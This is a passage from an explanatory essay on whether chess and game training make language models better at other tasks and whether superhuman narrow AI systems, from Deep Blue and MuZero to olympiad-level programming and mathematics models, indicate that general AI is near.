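| Programming contests | 25.2 | 25.2 |
| Practical programming | 41.3 | 39.8 |
| Predicting what code does | 73.3 | 72.3 |
| Reading comprehension | 85.2 | 83.6 |

According to the paper's introduction, chess training substantially improved coding, mathematics and logical reasoning. The table supports only the claim about logic. The gain in mathematics was 0.7 points. The full course of chess training left one programming score unchanged and lowered the others slightly.

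Even the gain on logic puzzles may have little to do with chess itself. In these puzzles, the solver uses clues to work out, for example, which person lives in which house, ruling out possibilities one at a time. The model scored 30.4 on them after imitating chess material, and 42.4 when the researchers then added reinforcement learning on mathematics rather than chess. With the same math training but no chess material, it scored only 28.0. The chess material therefore helped, but perhaps because it contained long stretches of careful reasoning. A fair comparison would use a copy of the model that imitated equally careful reasoning about something else.

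### How far does chess training carry within chess?

A model that has learned a broad understanding of chess should at least do well on different kinds of chess problem. In *Generalization or Memorization?*, Tang (2026) tested this with KinGPT, a very small language model with 25 million weights. It can only name chess moves, and it was trained only on positions paired with the best move.

Across 20 types of puzzle, KinGPT found the right first move 70.3% of the time. C1-4B, a chess-trained language model about 160 times its size, found it 53.6% of the time, although on a different sample of puzzles. Tang argues that high puzzle scores are therefore weak evidence that a model understands chess in any deeper sense. That is a reasonable conclusion about the scores, but it doesn't prove that the larger models learned nothing more than KinGPT did.

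The version of KinGPT trained on 13.3 million puzzle positions found the best move in 81.7% of positions from checkmate puzzles. Another version, trained on positions from complete games between chess engines, found the best move in only 2.2% of the puzzle positions, and most of its moves were illegal. But it had only 54,681 positions to learn from, about 244 times fewer, so its low score may reflect how little chess it learned rather than a failure of near transfer.

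Small changes in a prompt's wording can also have a large effect on scores. An earlier study reported that ChessGPT, another chess-trained model, went from 26.5% to 71.4% on checkmate puzzles when the prompt included an evaluation of the position. On Tang's puzzles, a similar hint raised its score only from 27.9% to 30.5%, so a reader's view of the model would depend heavily on which result they saw.

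Language models can still become strong at chess when trained on it. In *Causal Masking on Spatial Data*, Junkin and Nathanson (2025) trained one of Meta's Llama models on chess positions and estimated its rating at 2630, based on games against weakened versions of Stockfish. The model found the engine's top move 0.6% of the time before training and about 58% afterwards. Only tests outside chess could show whether it also improved at other tasks.

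### Why did the math scores rise?

The simplest explanation for the gains from games is that the model could already do much of the mathematics, and training helped it use that ability. After its first training on text, a model has learned to continue a passage but not to work through a question and state an answer, so almost any training that rewards careful, finished answers could help. This fits the SPIRAL results, where models that had already had such training gained only a point or two.

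Most of the improvement in the games themselves evidently didn't require self-play. Against a Gemini model, Qwen3-4B-Base won an average of 18.7% of its matches across six games before self-play, and 59.5% after training on three of those games. But an ordinary instruction-following model that the researchers hadn't trained on the games won 57.6%. In one dice game, the base model won 0.2% of its matches before self-play, while the instruction-following model won 97.6%.

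*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) also suggests that pretraining matters. In chess, and then in a small mathematics experiment, a model's error at predicting text before reinforcement learning was a good guide to its performance afterwards. We would expect this if reinforcement learning draws out existing ability, but it could also happen because better-prepared models learn new methods more easily.

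Part of the gain could be even more superficial. *Same Answer, New Box* (2026) examines how much of the apparent transfer is only a change in the format of answers. Programs usually grade these tests, and they may mark a correct answer wrong if they can't find it in the response. For multiple-choice questions, one widely used grader looks for a letter elsewhere in the text if there isn't one in the usual place. A model that learns to put its answer in the right place can gain points without solving any new problems.

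Formatting doesn't explain every result. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) trained a model on reasoning problems and found that it improved on other tests. Rewarding only the correct format changed the average on those tests by −0.03 points, and giving rewards at random changed it by −1.33. Imitating correct proofs didn't reproduce the improvement either. The model had to be rewarded for getting the problems right, as in the Snake experiment.

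The most interesting explanation is that models learn a procedure in one field and reuse it in another. Liu, Yu and colleagues had another language model look for such procedures in 290 games and 46,792 math solutions. It found case-by-case analysis in 72% of the games and 71% of the solutions from late in training. For example, a poker player might consider folding and then calling, and a student solving an equation might try *n* = 0, then *n* = 1, and so on. But a procedure can become more common as scores rise without causing the rise.

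A better test is to change the procedure and see whether performance in mathematics changes. In the puzzle study, reinforcement learning made the model less likely to propose hypotheses or backtrack. When the researchers added a bonus that restored both habits, the share of hard math problems solved within 32 attempts rose by another 7 percentage points over a matched model without the bonus. This is the best evidence here that something learned on puzzles helped with mathematics.

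A rise from 16% to 36% of problems solved within 32 attempts still doesn't show that the model could solve problems it couldn't solve before. If every problem were equally hard, a model with a 0.54% chance of success on each attempt would solve 16% of them within 32 attempts, since 1 − 0.9946³² ≈ 0.16. Raising that chance to 1.4% would be enough to solve 36%. The habits may have made rare successes more common, which is valuable but isn't the same as a new ability.

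The gains also depended partly on how closely the training resembled the tests. Training on Snake, which is played on a grid, helped most with math questions about coordinates and algebraic expressions. The rotation puzzles helped most with questions about angles and lengths. Thorndike and Woodworth would have expected this pattern, in which gains are concentrated where the tasks have elements in common.

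To separate these explanations, researchers would need to start with models that already answer questions well, train other copies for the same amount on something else, and use tests written later than all the training data. *GlyphBench* (2026) takes one of these steps by comparing a model trained on games with others trained on mathematics and on programming, and testing them all on the same reasoning problems. Model size also matters, and the models in these experiments had at most 14 billion weights. Several had never been trained to answer questions. The leading models have already had a great deal of that training, so SPIRAL's gains of 1.4 and 2.0 points are probably a better guide to what games could add to them than its gain of 10.5.

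## Does superhuman performance at one task show that general ability is near?

Training one language model on chess did little to improve its other skills, so success at one task doesn't necessarily bring wider ability. But people have often taken such success as a sign that general ability is near. This claim is testable if "near" means that a system about as general as a person will exist within ten years.

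### Broadening step by step

Kurzweil gave the best-known argument that narrow successes lead to general ability. In a passage from *The Singularity Is Near* that Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote, he expected narrow systems to cover broader domains, become more flexible and develop "multiple ways of approaching each problem". He thought engineers would achieve this by refining their methods, inventing new ones and combining them.

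The history of AI gives this argument some support. Developers used the same basic method to train the check readers of the 1990s and AlexNet, and they still use a version of it to train language models. Each useful product also brings in money for the next one. Chilson and Schwitzgebel disagree with Kurzweil about putting intelligence on a single scale, but they agree that there is "no sharp break between the narrow and the general". If so, enough small improvements to narrow systems could eventually produce general ability.

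But we can't work out from the argument how many steps remain, or which successes count as steps. Deep Blue's handmade chess features, for example, had almost no use outside computer chess.

### The first-step fallacy

For decades, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus criticized AI researchers for assuming that any improvement in a program was progress toward general intelligence. In *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012), he credits the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel with naming this mistake the *first-step fallacy* in the 1960s. Calling something a first step assumes that a last step exists and that the same path leads to it, and early success alone is no reason to believe either.

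Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared the mistake to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress toward landing on the moon. The monkey does get a few meters closer, but it can climb no higher than the treetop, and no one could infer that limit from its height above the ground.

In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2021) lists four common fallacies about AI, the first of which is that narrow and general intelligence lie on a continuum. She notes that people described Deep Blue, IBM's quiz-playing system Watson and the language model GPT-3 as steps toward something much larger. Like Dreyfus, she thinks common sense is the obstacle that keeps surprising researchers.

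Early success on part of a task can mislead people even about the rest of that task. Mitchell recalls a 2015 newspaper headline predicting that drivers would become permanent backseat passengers from 2020. Cars could already handle many ordinary roads by then, but unusual situations took far longer than expected. In a later list of "laws" of AI, the roboticist Rodney Brooks says that such special cases can take decades to find and fix unless people carefully restrict where a system operates.

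Mitchell also warns that people generalize from the names of tests. When a program outscored people on a set of questions called a reading comprehension test, one publication ran the headline that computers were getting better than humans at reading. The program had done better on one limited kind of question, possibly by using statistical shortcuts in the data.

GPT-3 fits Mitchell's argument less well than Deep Blue does. It could attempt a new task after seeing a few examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights, and developers went on to build much more capable general-purpose models in a similar way. People therefore had a better reason to call it a step toward general intelligence than they had with Deep Blue in 1997. Pointing out the first-step fallacy shows only that a conclusion doesn't follow from early success, so the conclusion may still be true.

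### Performance and competence

*Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise* (Brooks, 2015) distinguishes how well a machine does a task from the wider competence we would expect of a person who did it equally well. Chess programs play better than people, but Brooks argues that they are nowhere near human competence at chess. A strong human player can explain why a type of move is good and teach it to a beginner, while the programs of the time could only serve as practice opponents.

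His other example is a program that correctly labeled a photograph as a baby with a stuffed toy. A person who gave that label could also point to the baby, and would not mistake a collage of baby parts for a real one. The program located the baby too roughly to help a robot hand it a bottle, and could mislabel a collage as a real baby.

Brooks explained in a 2017 essay, quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), that we mistakenly judge machines the way we judge people. We are used to estimating how well a person would do other tasks from how well they do one, and we do the same with machines.

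Some of Brooks's examples are out of date. General-purpose models can now locate the baby in a photograph and generate explanations for a chess move, though the explanations are sometimes wrong. Brooks had written that nobody knew how long such improvements would take. A system's lack of wider competence today is therefore also weak evidence about when a later system will have it.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that one bizarre mistake can't rule out broad ability any more than one high score can establish it. They point out that optical illusions fool people too, and nobody concludes from this that people lack general intelligence.

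### Hofstadter's chess forecast

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter speculated that a program might one day beat anyone at chess, but not a program that only played chess. He expected such a program to have general intelligence, and thought it might turn down a game by saying "I'm bored with chess. Let's talk about poetry." *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, by Ernest Davis, quotes the passage.

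Deep Blue proved him wrong. Davis notes that it could choose extraordinarily good moves but could not answer "What is checkmate?" or say whether a bishop on a black square could ever reach a white one.

Davis, apparently writing after Kasparov won his first match against Deep Blue in 1996, still thought Hofstadter was right in a deeper sense, because Kasparov had stepped back from the game, worked out where the program was weak and steered toward those positions. Deep Blue won the rematch a year later, so this ability was not enough to keep people ahead at chess. But the amateur who beat KataGo with a ring of stones did much the same, so this ability can still matter against a superhuman program.

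The failed forecast shows that superhuman chess does not require general intelligence. It doesn't show that every other task can be mastered the same way, that general intelligence was far off in 1997, or that a general system could not become superb at chess. General-purpose models can now discuss poetry and play respectable chess, but they arrived long after the specialist engines and play far worse.

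Hofstadter came to think that Deep Blue's success at chess shows nothing about how people play. He says this in a profile quoted in Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*.

### The same answer from two methods

Roitblat argues that nobody can infer how a system solved a problem from the fact that it did. One of his examples is the problem of whether 31 dominoes, each the size of two squares, can cover the 62 squares of a checkerboard with two diagonally opposite corners removed.

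Suppose two opposite corners are removed from a red and black chessboard, and a program must determine whether dominoes can cover the remaining squares. One program might try every arrangement and report that none works. Another might use the fact that every domino covers one red square and one black square. The missing corners were both red, so 30 red squares and 32 black ones remain, and dominoes can't cover them all. Both programs answer "no", but only the coloring argument immediately settles the same question for a 100 by 100 board. It also helps with many other tiling problems.

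Roitblat is right that the answer alone can't prove which method produced it. But testers can change the size of the board, look at how the developers built the program, and see how much more work it needs to handle the next problem. Those checks can make one explanation much more likely than the other without proving it.

### How much should one result change our minds?

Bayes' rule, a formula for updating beliefs, shows how the strength of evidence depends on what else could have produced it. The calculation uses the *likelihood ratio*:

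probability of the result if general ability is near / probability of the result if it is not

As an illustration, someone might think there is a 10% chance that general ability is near, which is odds of 1 to 9. A team of experts then spends three years building a superhuman program for one card game. If the team's chance of success was 60% with general ability near and 50% otherwise, the likelihood ratio is 0.6/0.5 = 1.2. The odds become 1.2 to 9, and the probability that general ability is near rises to 1.2/10.2, or about 12%.

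Now suppose the team reuses its method, with almost no changes, on twenty very different tasks and does well on all of them. If the chance of that result was 50% if general ability is near and 10% if it isn't, the ratio is 5. The odds become 5 to 9, and the probability that general ability is near rises to 5/14, or about 36%.

When people engineer a system to outperform humans at one task, its success is usually weak evidence that general ability is near, because skilled engineers can often achieve this either way. Success with a method that can be reused on other tasks is stronger evidence, because it is harder to explain as the result of work on one task. Hofstadter in effect saw almost no chance that a machine could play superhuman chess without general intelligence. If he had been right, Deep Blue's victory would have been almost conclusive evidence of general intelligence.

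Small pieces of evidence can add up. Ten independent results, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.2, would raise the probability that general ability is near from 10% to about 41%. But ten board-game programs that all rely on the same kind of search are not independent. After the first few succeed, the others are likely to succeed whether or not general ability is near, so each adds very little evidence.

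Nobody knows the true probabilities, and people can easily choose them after a result to justify their reaction to it. Writing them down beforehand helps prevent this and shows how much a failure should count. If the team tries the twenty tasks and does not succeed, the ratio is 0.5/0.9, and the belief should fall from 10% to about 6%.

### From AlphaGo to MuZero

Over about four years, Google DeepMind removed much of the human knowledge from its game-playing programs.

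| Program | Human games used in training | Rules supplied for the search | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (2016) | About 30 million positions | Yes | Go |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | None | Yes | Go |
| AlphaZero (2017) | None | Yes | Go, chess and shogi |
| MuZero (2019) | None | No | Go, chess, shogi and 57 Atari games |

AlphaGo started by imitating strong human players, and it used board features that its designers had chosen by hand. It beat Lee Sedol four games to one. AlphaGo Zero learned only from self-play and, after three days of training, beat the version that had played Lee 100–0. AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi.

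MuZero also learns to predict the effects of its moves. One part of its network turns the board or screen into a list of numbers. A second takes that list and a possible move, then produces a new list and an expected reward. A third uses each list to estimate which moves are promising and how well the game is going, much as AlphaZero's network does. MuZero chains these predictions to look several moves ahead without a program that applies the rules. Its developers still told it which moves were legal in the current position.

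MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and did slightly better at Go. On Atari games, its median score was about 20 times that of a human tester. But it scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge, in which a player must make a long series of correct moves before earning any points. It also trained on 20 billion frames of each Atari game, which would take more than ten years to play at normal speed.

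AlphaGo's victory was like the card-game result in the example, because its developers had built it for Go. AlphaZero and MuZero were better evidence of progress toward general ability, because the same method worked on games that had previously needed separate designs. But each game still had its own trained network, so these results were much weaker evidence that one trained system would soon handle many kinds of work.

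General-purpose models later came mainly from next-word prediction rather than from larger versions of MuZero. MuZero's success could still be a reason to expect general ability sooner, because it showed how much a learning method could do without built-in knowledge.

### Programming contests

OpenAI tested a specialist against general-purpose models in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025). It started with o1, a general-purpose model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI then adapted o1 into o1-ioi, the specialist, for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students.

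The specialist had extra training on programming and used a selection procedure that people had designed. It wrote 10,000 candidate programs for each part of a problem. The procedure ran them on test inputs, grouped those that gave the same outputs and ranked the groups to decide which programs to submit.

OpenAI also simulated contests from CodeForces, a competition website, using problems published after the models' training data ended.

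| System | CodeForces rating | Percentile |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 | 89th |
| o1-ioi, with extra training only | 1807 | 93rd |
| o1-ioi, also rejecting programs that failed the public tests | 2092 | 96th |
| o1-ioi, with the full selection procedure | 2214 | 98th |
| o3, an early version | 2724 | 99.8th |

Specializing o1 for programming contests raised its rating by 541 points, 407 of which came from selecting better answers rather than from the extra training. The next general-purpose model, o3, was rated 510 points higher than the specialized o1. It had no handmade contest strategy, but it had learned to check its own work. For some problems, it wrote a slow, simple program that was easy to get right, then checked whether its faster solution gave the same outputs.

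o3 also outscored the specialist on the olympiad problems, though under less equal conditions. The specialist competed live, with ten hours for six problems and at most 50 submissions per problem. It scored 213 out of 600, better than about half the contestants. It would have averaged 156 if it had chosen its submissions at random. OpenAI later gave the same problems to o3, which scored 395.64 with 50 submissions per problem, above the gold medal threshold of about 360. The specialist needed 10,000 submissions per problem to pass that threshold.

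OpenAI ran the o3 test itself after the event, though it says the problems were not in the training data. In 2025 it competed live, entering a group of general-purpose models in the olympiad's online AI track. OpenAI reports that they outscored all but five of 330 human contestants and that it had not trained any of them specifically for the event.

These results show that a new general-purpose model can quickly overtake a specialist. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, about three months after o1-ioi competed. But the results don't show that generality itself made o3 better, because o3 also had much more reinforcement learning than o1, and OpenAI doesn't say how much of that training was on programming. A specialist made from o3, as o1-ioi was from o1, might have beaten o3.

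### Mathematics olympiads

The International Mathematical Olympiad gives school students six problems, worth seven points each, in two sessions of four and a half hours. In 2024 Google DeepMind entered two specialist systems. AlphaProof searched for proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step. It had trained itself on millions of problems, using a method based on AlphaZero's. AlphaGeometry 2 combined a language model with a program that derives geometric facts.

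| | DeepMind's specialists, 2024 | Gemini Deep Think, 2025 | OpenAI's experimental model, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score out of 42 | 28 | 35 | 35 |
| Gold medal threshold | 29 | 35 | 35 |
| Form of the problems | People translated them into formal language | Ordinary language | Ordinary language |
| Time | Minutes to three days per problem | Contest limit | Contest limit |
| Graders | Two mathematicians | Official olympiad graders | Three former medalists |

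The 2025 models had a harder job because nobody translated the problems for them and they had to finish on time. They solved all but the last of the six problems. The seven-point gain is less informative than the change in conditions because the scores come from different sets of problems.

Calling the 2025 entries general-purpose needs some qualification. Google gave its model a collection of good solutions to mathematics problems and some general advice on olympiad questions. OpenAI said its result came from general-purpose reinforcement learning rather than methods specific to the contest, but outsiders could not check this. Both models were still much less specialized than AlphaProof, which could work only on problems written in Lean.

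By 2026, general-purpose models were attempting problems without known answers. OpenAI reports, for example, that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture. That result is stronger evidence of broad ability than a similar one from AlphaProof would be, because GPT-5.6 Sol also finished a Pokémon game.

### Where specialists still win

Specialist systems still outperform general-purpose models at some tasks, including chess, where engines remain far ahead. AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein structures, had a median score of 92.4 out of 100 in a 2020 blind test, close to the accuracy of laboratory measurements. It compares a protein's chemical sequence with related sequences from other species and predicts the positions of the protein's atoms. Its designers built some of the relevant geometry into the network. A language model can explain the result or run AlphaFold for a user, but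 scientists still rely on specialist systems to make the prediction.

Goldfeder and colleagues, who favor specialized AI, expect competition to reinforce this pattern because buyers will drop systems that are too costly or inaccurate for their work. Buyers do care about cost and accuracy, but the cheapest adequate system is sometimes a general one they already have.

Eric Drexler, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed another route to broad ability in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He expected companies to automate the tasks in AI research one at a time, which would make new AI systems quicker and cheaper to build. Eventually, a large collection of specialized services could include one that develops new services on request. The collection could then handle almost any task, even if no single system in it could.

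Drexler's collection answers part of the objection to a bundle of narrow programs, because it could build a new program for a fault that nobody had listed, which a fixed bundle could not do. Something would still have to recognize what kind of program was needed, and that may be most of the problem.

Drexler's forecast looks partly right so far. Companies now sell single models that do thousands of tasks, which are more unified than the products he emphasized. But those models also write and call narrow programs, as GPT-6 Astra did when it built a route finder for one of its games. A general model used this way doesn't have to outperform a specialized program, but it does have to be able to select one when it is useful.

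A specialized system tends to outperform a general model when the task stays the same, people need it done many times and the result can be scored exactly. It also has an advantage when the inputs are unlike ordinary text or images, or when users need a guarantee, such as a proof that a computer can check. A general model tends to do better when the request is vague, examples are scarce or the task keeps changing.

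When a specialized system and a general model are both accurate enough for a task, the choice between them can still depend on cost. Suppose the specialized system costs $1 million to build and 1 cent per use, while the general model has no extra setup cost and costs 51 cents per use. The specialized system saves 50 cents per use, so it recovers its building cost after two million uses. If the general model's price falls to 11 cents per use, recovering that cost takes ten million uses.

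A company with the same pump at thousands of sites might build a specialized AI system to detect that pump's common faults. It would have little reason to build one for a single pump with an unexplained fault. In that case, a general model could help an engineer list possible causes, then write a small program to check them against the plant's records.
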